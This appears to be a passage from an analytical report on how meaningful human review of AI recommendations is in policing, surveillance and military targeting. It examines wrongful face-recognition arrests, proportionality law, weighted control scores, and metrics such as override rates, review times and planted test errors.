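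The same thing appears to have happened to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking in February 2023. The software matched her old police photograph to an image of a suspect, and the victim picked her from a line-up of photographs. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. That is a fair criticism of his officers, and it also shows that their involvement did little to protect her.

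In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a face-recognition result alone, or follow such a result with a photographic line-up unless they had independent evidence. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after face-recognition matches, and that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified this way without other evidence linking them to the crime. These cases do not give an error rate, because eight is a minimum and nobody knows how many arrests have followed such matches.

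Experiments help explain why human review of machine output can add so little. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces produced by passport-screening software. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while highly trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Daily practice was evidently not enough to improve accuracy, perhaps because staff rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

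### A risk score that officers usually kept

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer further violence. A police officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level, but Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic level in about 95 percent of cases.

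VioGén would have a ratio of 100 percent and an override rate of about 5 percent. Neither figure shows whether officers should have changed more scores. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a review of 98 killings of women found that the system had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but many women in the system receive low ratings, so some killings would occur in that group even if the tool ranked cases well. To judge the officers, an investigator would have to check the case files for what the officers knew that the questionnaire left out.

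VioGén also makes the boundary between human and machine hard to draw, because the software calculates the score from answers the officer enters. A frightened woman may leave something out, or an officer may record a threat as less serious than it was, and the software will still produce an official-looking score. An officer who accepts that score may be deferring partly to their own earlier mistake.

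### Who follows the advice

Some people are more likely than others to accept a machine's output. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

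Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence, and how the adviser's competence was described also affected their responses. A short course that teaches officers what AI can do, but not how it fails, might therefore make their review worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft, so the result may not apply to a trained Patriot crew.

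Police officers do not seem to accept every recommendation. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers advice from a realistic mock predictive-policing system. They varied whether the advice agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that agreed with their intuition, and the explanations had no effect on their trust.

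This behaviour protects people when the officer's intuition is right and the software is wrong. But an officer who wrongly suspects a young man will probably follow the software if it also flags him, and may ignore it if it correctly clears him.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias. Participants followed a prediction from an algorithm no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A later experiment with civil servants, soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Over-reliance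 therefore varies with the task and setting, and an auditor can't assume that a human reviewer adds nothing.

### Errors that people caught

Stanislav Petrov's decision on 26 September 1983 is the best-known example of a person rejecting a false alarm. A Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had radar as a separate source of evidence and a good idea of what a real attack would look like.

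Faster software would not necessarily make such a judgement easier. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a missile usually reaches its target in less than 30 minutes, and that officers may use any time gained from AI to check whether its warning is correct.

A single success could be luck, so evidence from many decisions is more useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, provides such evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff used a tool that scored each call for risk, and then decided whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and the researchers later compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

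Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they were not relying on the score alone. The ratio would have been 100 percent for this hotline, as it would have been for VioGén.

Human analysts can also be better than the software at identifying objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Pentagon figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy dropped below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then, but the figures suggest that analysts could once have corrected many of its mistakes if they had time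 to study the images and didn't just confirm the labels.

Combining people and software can work well when they judge separately. In a 2018 study, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared forensic face examiners with face-recognition algorithms. Combining one examiner's score with the best algorithm's gave the most accurate results, better than two examiners together. The examiners had formed their opinions without seeing the algorithm's answer. In the Detroit cases, by contrast, the witness saw a photograph of a person the software had selected.

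### What effective review requires

Four conditions recur in these cases: time, information, authority to refuse, and independent evidence. A lack of time is the easiest to see. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the alleged 20 seconds in Gaza would allow only a very superficial check. But extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at something that could change the decision. The military had years to correct its file on the Minab school, and the Detroit police arrested Williams more than a year after the theft.

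Reviewers also need information about the case and how the machine fails. The Patriot crew knew what an anti-radiation missile looked like on their screen but had little training in recognizing a false one. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little general knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for such information. An officer using face recognition, for example, needs to know that a search returns similar faces even when the right person isn't in the collection.

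Authority to refuse depends on more than having the option to reject a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues note that operators who override the machine may be blamed if they turn out to be wrong, whereas those who follow it can blame the machine. By his own account, Petrov was reprimanded by his superiors over his paperwork after he had been right. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations, yet they overrode them more often when the score was wrong. Requiring approval need not suppress disagreement if supervisors are willing to give it.

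The successes and failures differ most clearly in whether people had independent evidence. Petrov had ground radar as a separate source, and the hotline staff had the caller. The contractor in Detroit had only the video that the software had already searched, and the Patriot crew had a display without the wider air picture. Independence is a matter of degree, since two sources can share an old mistake, but a force can at least ask where each piece of evidence came from. At Minab, the evidence that could have stopped the strike was in a database that the targeting system did not check.

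## The ratio in proportionality assessments

At Minab, the targeting file misidentified the building. An attack can also be unlawful when the file is right, if the attackers expect it to do too much harm to civilians for what it would achieve. Lawyers call this test proportionality, and they use the same word for two other tests, one for interference with rights such as privacy and one for police use of force. A government might offer a high human-involvement ratio as evidence that it had passed any of the three.

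| Test | Question | What a record of human involvement could help show |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in attack | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated? | Whether anyone was in a position to weigh the two |
| Proportionality in human rights law | Is the interference suited to a legitimate aim, no more intrusive than necessary, and fairly balanced? | Whether someone checked the machine's output before it affected a person |
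| Proportionality of police force | Was the force necessary, and in keeping with the threat? | Whether an officer made the decision to use force |

### One attack at a time

The proportionality rule for attacks comes from Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must not launch it if they expect excessive civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

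Zając (2023), a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, divides the proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm would be excessive. The first is largely a matter of physics, and software already helps staff predict whether a bomb dropped on a bridge would also bring down the flats beside it. The second depends on the commander's plan, since a tank blocking tomorrow's main route matters more than the same tank elsewhere. The third requires comparing harm with advantage, which have no common unit. Zając thinks that software could make the estimate but that no AI below human-level intelligence could decide what is excessive.

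The three parts can have different ratios. If software makes every estimate and an officer decides every time whether the harm is excessive, the ratio is zero for the first part and 100 percent for the third. An officer who reads "two expected deaths" and can't check the figure judges only whether two would be too many.

The legal test also depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. A death toll higher than anyone could have expected does not by itself make a strike unlawful, but a strike that the commander expected to cause a massacre may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody.

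An average over many attacks can't show whether a particular attack is proportionate. Suppose a commander orders 100 attacks. He expects no civilian deaths from 99 of them and 60 from the last, which will destroy one empty supply lorry. The average is 0.6 expected deaths per attack, which seems low, but the last attack is still unlawful. The human-involvement ratio is even less informative, because it includes neither civilian harm nor military advantage.

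Several strikes can sometimes count as one attack. Zając quotes the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which says that an attack carried out in a concerted manner in many places can only be judged as a whole. A coordinated operation against an air-defence network might therefore need one proportionality judgement for thirty strikes, though a commander still could not average over a whole war.

Individual log entries are more useful than the ratio. If an entry records no human involvement in a strike, an inspector can ask who decided on it and when that person weighed the expected harm. A commander may have done both beforehand.

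### Judgements made in advance

Zając describes three ways an autonomous weapon could comply with the proportionality rule without itself judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. The simplest is to use the weapon where there are no civilians, which he thinks covers most naval targets and almost all aerial ones.

A commander can also set a limit on how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying a particular target. The weapon then calls off the attack if it estimates that the harm would exceed that limit. Zając compares this to a pilot carrying out a general's order, since the pilot often doesn't know what the target is worth either. He says the commander's judgement has an "expiry date". A rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

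His most controversial proposal is a "price tag" for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a tank in a given sector. The weapon would count only the general benefit of destroying a tank, not any special importance of a particular one. It would therefore tend to undervalue its targets and attack less often than a human crew would.

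Critics quoted by Zając say that nobody can know in advance the value of destroying a radar installation, and that assigning such values trivialises the judgement. He replies that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so every commander who uses them judges proportionality in advance. He adds that reasonable people can agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, while killing one usually is not.

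This is a good answer to anyone who thinks advance judgements are impossible. It is less helpful for choosing the limit, because a weapon needs an exact number and the range between one and 100 is wide. Zając says it would be a mark of insanity to accept making seven families homeless to save a life but refuse to make eight homeless. A commander can avoid the problem by setting a very low limit, but this means giving up some lawful attacks, which Zając accepts.

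How well the limit protects people also depends on the software's estimates. If the commander allows one expected death and the weapon can detect people in the street but not indoors, it may attack a tank beside a crowded block of flats. Even with perfect estimates, a limit of one death per tank would permit 200 deaths if the weapons destroyed 200 tanks. Human crews under the same limit could cause as many deaths, but a large number of autonomous weapons might do so much faster.

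The ratio for all these attacks is 100 percent if an analyst counts limits set beforehand as human involvement, and zero if not. Neither figure shows whether the limits were still valid when the weapon struck. An inspector would learn more from how long before the strike each judgement was made.

### When an estimate replaces a judgement

Decision-support systems leave a person to decide whether the expected harm is excessive, but the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Taylor Woodcock warn that the systems can still change how that person decides. Woodcock calls them a "choice architecture" because they determine which options commanders see and how those options appear. She is concerned that militaries use them to reduce the points at which a person would otherwise stop and think. Dorsey worries that a judgement about law and ethics becomes a calculation and leaves out considerations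 that are hard to quantify.

Armed forces used numbers in this way before they had AI. American commanders worked with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from someone more senior. The value did not determine whether a strike was lawful. But a number like this can anchor officers' judgment. If they know that strikes with up to ten expected civilian deaths don't need a general's approval, they may start to see ten as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

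The human-involvement ratio would not change if the cut-off for senior review did. Suppose staff plan 100 strikes, of which 70 have no expected civilian deaths, 25 have between one and ten, and five have more than ten. A cut-off of zero sends 30 strikes to the general, while a cut-off of ten sends only five. The other 25 no longer get senior review, but an officer still approves every strike, so the ratio stays at 100 percent.

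Another danger is that the officer sees the estimate too early. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm before anyone asks whether that harm would be excessive. They might use a smaller bomb or wait until a nearby market has closed. If the screen shows one recommended strike and "three expected deaths", the officer may consider only whether three is too many. Dorsey and Marta Bo have argued that reliance on such systems shifts attention from avoiding civilian harm to justifying it.

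These warnings rest mainly on legal argument and on research into automation in other fields. An experiment in which trained commanders judged the same attacks with and without a numerical estimate would strengthen them. Unaided commanders are also biased. Zając cites scholars who found that they tend to overrate the advantage of their preferred moves and to value their own troops above enemy civilians. Software can compare an estimate with a fixed limit regardless of whether the commander favours the strike. A limit could therefore restrain an overconfident commander, provided that officers treat it as a maximum and not as an allowance to use up.

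### Proportionality of an interference with rights

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but lets governments interfere with it for purposes such as preventing crime. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set out four questions for deciding whether an interference with a right is proportionate. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Would a less intrusive measure have been enough? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

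A record of human checks is most relevant to the last two. If an operator dismisses false alerts before officers act on them, fewer innocent people have to prove who they are. How much the check protects them depends on how it works. Part of the framework in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) deals with how such checks work. The framework is for British intelligence agencies and police that run automated analysis on data they have already collected.

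The framework has six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. The human inspection factor covers when people look at intermediate results, whether automated filters have already removed some of them, and whether people can understand those results and perhaps act on them. It also covers whether a filter feeds another decision or system before anyone looks, how the algorithm's uncertainty affects the amount and sensitivity of the data people must inspect, and whether there are enough people to inspect it.

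A ratio is not enough to answer any of these questions. If an agency's analysts read every report its software produces, the ratio for reports is 100 percent. But if one of the software's filters has already sent 400 names to a border watchlist, the analysts read the reports too late to keep those 400 people off it.

Janjeva and colleagues deliberately produce no overall score. Their questions are meant to prompt discussion. A riskier proposal should get more internal scrutiny, but no combination of answers makes it "proportionate" or "not proportionate". They also cite the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by British public bodies. The Tribunal warned that describing a compliance failure as a risk does not excuse it, so an agency that broke the law could not defend itself with a good score.

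Fourteen people from government agencies, law enforcement and legal practice outside government were interviewed between September 2022 and January 2023. Lawyers generally had the most doubts about metrics, though they did not all agree. One law-enforcement interviewee feared that a mathematical approach would give "false confidence" in middling cases, where the details matter most. Another said some intrusions were too brief or too hard to predict to be captured by a number. A government lawyer preferred an old-fashioned assessment of whether there was enough evidence to support the line of inquiry.

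Other interviewees saw some use for numbers. A lawyer outside government thought percentages could help agencies explain a case to the Judicial Commissioners, who review surveillance warrants, but doubted that a metric could reflect every difference between cases. Another interviewee suggested scoring each surveillance technique for intrusiveness. Agencies would have to adjust the scores for "cocktails of techniques", because techniques used together can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

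Fourteen people, mostly practitioners, can't represent the profession, and they were discussing measures of intrusion, not of human involvement. But their main objection applies to both kinds of measure. A percentage may help an agency describe its practice while leaving out the facts that make one case justified and another not.

### More inspection can mean more intrusion

A higher ratio of human-involved decisions can count against proportionality in surveillance, because human review may itself be an intrusion when someone has to read a private message or study a stranger's face. In a military strike, by contrast, careful human review of a target usually helps protect civilians.

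Suppose software searches a million messages and flags 2,000, which analysts then read, so people take part in 0.2 percent of the classifications. If the agency also has analysts read 8,000 unflagged messages to look for anything the software missed, the ratio rises to 1 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if they read all one million. Reading the extra 8,000 may turn up a few more messages of interest, but the analysts will also have read thousands from people whom nobody suspects.

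A rising ratio can also be a sign of worse software. Janjeva and colleagues expect that people will have to inspect more results as an algorithm becomes less certain, which in this case means reading more private messages.

The interviewees disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it important that a machine could make an initial selection without any person seeing the data. A law-enforcement lawyer was more cautious, saying that a computer should not do anything a human would not be allowed to do, and that if it met that condition it might "perhaps" be less intrusive. Janjeva and colleagues also report the view that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine does the processing.

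If the first view is right, a proportionate system could have a low ratio for classifications and a high one for actions. With police cameras, operators would look at very few of the scanned faces but would check every alert before an officer stopped anyone. If the intrusion lies in the processing, a low ratio for classifications does not reduce it, since the software has still scanned everyone.

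### *Bridges* and the 2026 ruling

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over two uses of live face recognition, in December 2017 and March 2018. He won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, though not on proportionality. The court held that the force's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law" because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. Human involvement was part of the problem, since people had made those choices with too few rules to guide them.

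The court did not strictly need to decide whether the interference was proportionate, but it considered the argument anyway. Bridges wanted the judges to consider the effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. They refused because his claim concerned the effect on him, which they considered negligible. The court said that the impact on other people was "not a question of simple multiplication", as quoted by Janjeva and colleagues, and that the balancing exercise calls for judgement and is not mathematical.

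That reasoning is also a problem for anyone who offers a ratio as proof of a fair balance. If the court would not add up the intrusions on thousands of people, a claimant could object to a police force averaging its safeguards over those same people. A person stopped without a proper check gets no benefit from the 99 percent of cases in which officers did check.

The court's approach has a weakness, though, because it lets the police point to benefits for the whole community but limits the claimant to the harm to one person. Janjeva and colleagues cite the objection that face recognition puts whole groups under surveillance, so intrusions that are negligible individually may be disproportionate together. British surveillance law partly reflects this concern, with special rules for bulk datasets that are mostly about people of no interest to the agencies.

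South Wales Police also relied on a human check, since officers would not act on an alert unless an operator agreed with the match. The court held that this check was not enough to meet the force's duty to guard against discrimination. The duty concerned the steps the force itself took, and the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone they have never met, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. A log showing that an operator had checked every alert would not have addressed either objection.

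A second challenge failed on 21 April 2026. It was brought by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped near London Bridge after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, they argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy was so permissive that the force's use of the cameras could not be in accordance with the law. The High Court found that the policy had clear criteria for deployment, which prevented individual officers from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the judges also held that the policy let the claimants foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of travelling through an area with the cameras.

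The police argued that the cameras involved only "minimal" invasions of privacy, because the system automatically deletes the data of anyone not on a watchlist (Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). By this argument, most passers-by are protected because no human looks at their data, and the human check matters only for the few who, like Thompson, trigger an alert.

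The judges ruled that the claimants' rights had not been breached. But the case depended on whether the policy constrained the police sufficiently, so the ruling does not establish that every future deployment or stop will be proportionate. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* says that the police paid Thompson a settlement and that he was seeking to appeal. It also says that a new policy in September 2024, after the legal action began, stopped the police from putting some broad categories of people on watchlists. That change would not have affected the human-involvement ratio, but it may have protected more people than another check at the camera would have done, because someone who isn't on the list can't trigger a correct match.

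### Proportionality of police force

The proportionality test for police use of force gives the suspect's life and safety as much weight as anyone else's, whereas the test for attacks in war does not count the deaths of enemy fighters as civilian harm. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Under the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), officers must act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate objective.

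As with attacks, a ratio calculated over many incidents can't show whether the force used in any one of them was proportionate. An officer personally decides on almost every use of handcuffs, batons and guns, so a police force could report a ratio close to 100 percent whether its officers were restrained or brutal. AI is more likely to influence what officers believe before they arrive, for example by identifying a man in a station as an armed suspect.

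The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem, without AI, in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, an armed Irish republican group. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and there was no bomb in the car. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, and did not find that their own actions violated the right to life. By ten votes to nine, it held that the United Kingdom had violated that right in how it controlled and organised the operation. One reason was that the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

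The mistake in Gibraltar came before anyone fired, when officials passed on an assumption as fact. If a control room told armed officers that a man was a bomber because software had matched his face, a court could likewise ask how the control room had allowed for error. The officers who fired would probably have had the least chance to find the mistake. Janjeva and colleagues quote a law-enforcement interviewee who said that, because of counter-terrorism officers' powers and firearms, a misdirected action can have irreversible consequences.

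### Scores for control and proportionality

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on these judgements anyway. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* sets a pass mark for its weighted control score and bases that mark partly on proportionality. The calculation starts from *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. A weapon on the borderline would need a score of 1 − 1/*R* for the ability to override it. If *R* is 4, the required score is 0.75. The paper uses 15, which gives about 0.93.

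That figure covers only one of the five dimensions. For the others (understanding, prediction, time to intervene and later audit), the borderline score is π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. Since the override dimension has a weight of 0.30, the overall pass mark is

0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

| *R* | Required override score | Pass mark when π = 0.85 | Pass mark when π = 1 |
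|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.925 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.889 | 0.994 |

The paper scores eleven cyber operations attributed to states, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and the NotPetya malware that spread from Ukraine. Their scores range from 0.19 to 0.66, well below the pass mark of 0.875. A hypothetical defensive system with thorough legal review, logging and a stop button scores 0.91. It passes when π is at most 0.90 and fails for wholly civilian targets.

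The law does not set a value for *R*. Military advantage and civilian deaths have no common unit, so a commander could not tell whether an attack had a ratio of 4 or 15, and the paper acknowledges that no court has adopted 15. Under the paper's formula, an *R* of 1 would give a required override score of zero, so a weapon would need no means of stopping it. The formula is also a choice, since others require more control as *R* rises too. With 1 − 1/√*R*, for example, the override requirement at *R* = 15 would be 0.74 instead of 0.93.

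The treatment of π is harder to defend. If a target is 85 percent likely to be civilian, the law of war already requires attackers to presume that it is civilian and not attack it. Better logs and a stop button would not make it a lawful target. The paper acknowledges that passing does not certify compliance and that each dimension needs a separate check. In its example, a weapon with perfect scores on the other dimensions could pass with an override score of only 0.60.

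To justify its weights, the paper cites the EU AI Act's requirement for a stop button, guidance from the ICRC, and a study in which panels valued human oversight, predictability and accountability in autonomous weapons. These sources support including the dimensions, but none implies that overriding should count for 30 percent and auditing for 10. The paper calls its weights illustrative and outlines a panel of 8 to 15 experts, not yet convened, who could set better ones.

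The paper's negative finding is less sensitive to the weights, because every real operation scored lower than the borderline weapon on all five dimensions. The invented system's pass is fragile, since three separate runs of a language model using the same scoring rules put it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. Those runs also scored the real operations lower than the paper had.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a proportionality assessment made jointly by a human and an AI system. In the scenario, a cyberattack would disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut off hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. The model tracks human expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the AI's authority and the human's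 mental workload over time.

The AI's authority changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the AI's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Trust later collapses and the AI loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the mission window, which Maathuis and Cools interpret as a failure to meet the legal standard. The team would have to delay the attack, replan it or call it off.

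The percentage has no clear legal meaning, though caution seems sensible when hospitals are at risk. A commander has to decide whether this attack, at the planned time, would cause excessive harm. The commander cannot determine that from the share of an hour in which the score is positive, whether it is 44 or 90 percent.

The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. When people take authority back, both the advantage and the proportionality score fall. This may be reasonable if the AI works faster and the attack depends on speed. But the main advantage of disabling an air-defence network is that aircraft can fly past it, whoever made the decision. More human control can therefore make an attack look less proportionate even when the expected civilian harm has not changed.

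Maathuis and Cools cite no data for the starting values or for the weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and give no formula for the proportionality score. One of the equations also seems to contradict their explanation that giving the AI more authority reduces the human's workload. As printed, it makes workload fall faster when people do more of the work themselves. Maathuis and Cools propose connecting the uncertainty value to live risk data and adding a better estimate of civilian harm. These changes would improve two of the inputs, but someone would still have to justify the weights.

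## Measures of the quality of oversight

Weighted scores for control depend on weights that nobody has agreed on. An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject the machine's recommendations, how many of its errors they catch, and how many correct recommendations they reject.

### Three units with the same ratio

Three units each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. People review every one, so each unit has a human-involvement ratio of 100 percent. Unit A rejects five recommendations, all of them wrong. Unit B rejects 125, of which 80 are wrong. Unit C also rejects 125 but picks them at random, so it catches 12.5 errors on average.

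| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-involvement ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of the 100 errors caught | 5% | 80% | about 12.5% |
| Share of the 900 correct recommendations rejected | 0% | 5% | about 12.5% |
| Errors among approved recommendations | 9.5% | 2.3% | about 10% |

B and C have the same override rate, and only error detection distinguishes them. C's reviewers blocked more than 100 sound recommendations, and the ones they approved still contain the same share of errors as the machine's original output. The causal responsibility measure would also fail to distinguish B from C if both spread their rejections across the machine's labels in the same way.

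The share of errors caught can mislead by itself, because a unit that rejected all 1,000 recommendations would catch every error. An inspector therefore also needs the share of correct recommendations that reviewers rejected. Subtracting the second share from the first gives 75 points for B, 5 for A, and zero for both C and a unit that rejects everything. But this gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, when wrongly approving a strike may kill a family and wrongly rejecting one may leave a missile launcher in action. Reporting both shares is therefore safer.

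Unit A did badly, but it never rejected a correct recommendation. Its reviewers can evidently recognise some errors, and may reject a recommendation only when they are certain it is wrong. If their managers discourage rejections, as some managers did in the Polish employment offices, more training will not help much.

### Override rate and review time

An analyst can calculate an override rate from just a log of each recommendation and the final action, but has to decide what counts as an override. For example, an officer might accept a target but choose a smaller bomb.

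The override rate depends on the software as much as on the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of errors and never reject a correct recommendation. If better software cuts the number of errors from 100 to 20 per 1,000 recommendations, their override rate falls from 8 percent to 1.6 percent. The reviewers are as good as before, but the drop could be mistaken for growing complacency.

An override rate can still expose poor review if tests have established how often the machine is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so

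share of errors caught ≤ override rate / machine's error rate

For Unit A, the limit is 0.5/10, or 5 percent. The formula sets no useful limit for Units B and C, because they rejected more recommendations than there were errors. Spanish officers changed about 5 percent of VioGén's risk scores, so if the software had misjudged 20 percent of cases, they could have corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes.

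Measuring review time requires a record of when the reviewer opened a case and when they decided it. A very short time is good evidence that the reviewer did not check the case properly. If the relevant video lasts three minutes, an officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds did not watch it all at normal speed. A long time is much weaker evidence of a proper check, since the officer may have left the case open while answering the phone.

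Average review time can hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 90 cases and ten minutes on each of the other ten averages about 65 seconds per case, although the median is five seconds. Even the full distribution needs interpretation, because an experienced reviewer may settle an easy case quickly or may have studied the area before the recommendation arrived. A log of which images and databases the reviewer opened would help, though it would not show whether the reviewer examined them.

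### When nobody knows which recommendations were wrong

The three-unit example assumes that someone knows which 100 recommendations were wrong, but in combat often nobody does. A strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building, and the force that ordered it may be unable to inspect the site. Aerial footage can show that the building collapsed but not whether the man inside was a fighter. Staff who look him up in the database that produced the recommendation may find the same mistake there.

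The errors that come to light are an unrepresentative sample. The attack on the school in Minab drew attention because it killed so many children in a building that people could easily identify. A strike on a man alone on a road at night, wrongly labelled as a fighter, might never lead to an investigation. When an officer calls off a strike, the target usually moves on, and nobody learns whether the officer was right.

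Police generally find out more, but it can take a long time. An identity check in the street can expose a false match within minutes, whereas evidence that clears an arrested suspect may take months to appear. Risk scores are even harder to check because acting on a score changes the outcome. If VioGén rates a woman at high risk and the police protect her, the absence of an attack could mean that the protection worked or that the score was too high.

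Detection rates are also uncertain when they are based on few errors. If a reviewer's cases include ten errors in a year and the reviewer catches eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. A ranking of individual reviewers based on such figures would mostly reflect chance.

A partial remedy is to have a second team, with more time and additional sources, review a random sample of approved cases. In 100 approvals from each unit, the team should find nine or ten errors from A, two or three from B, and about ten from C. That would usually be enough to show that B's review was better. This check would not help if the second team relied on the same outdated file as the first.

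### Planted errors

An examiner can also insert recommendations known to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many they reject. Airport security already does something similar. Software superimposes images of guns, knives or bombs on X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message after the screener responds saying that the threat was not real.

For a military or police test, the examiner would need realistic false cases, preferably modelled on mistakes the system has made before. The system would also have to prevent anyone from acting on a false case that a reviewer approved. If that safeguard failed, the test could send a missile or an armed officer to an innocent person. Testing with recorded cases in an exercise is much safer, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

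The frequency of planted errors also affects the result. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a particular kind of object in computer images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A test with many planted errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers do in their ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

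Planting errors less often makes the test slower. If reviewers catch about 80 percent of planted errors, an examiner needs roughly 60 planted errors to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. At one planted error per 500 recommendations, someone who reviews 100 recommendations a day would need 300 working days to see that many. A force could pool results across a unit, but it would then not know which members needed help.

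Regularly planting errors may be worthwhile even if the resulting figure overstates how well reviewers perform, because reviewers who expect errors tend to look harder for them. But a reviewer might dismiss a genuine recommendation as another test, which in air defence could mean ignoring a real missile.

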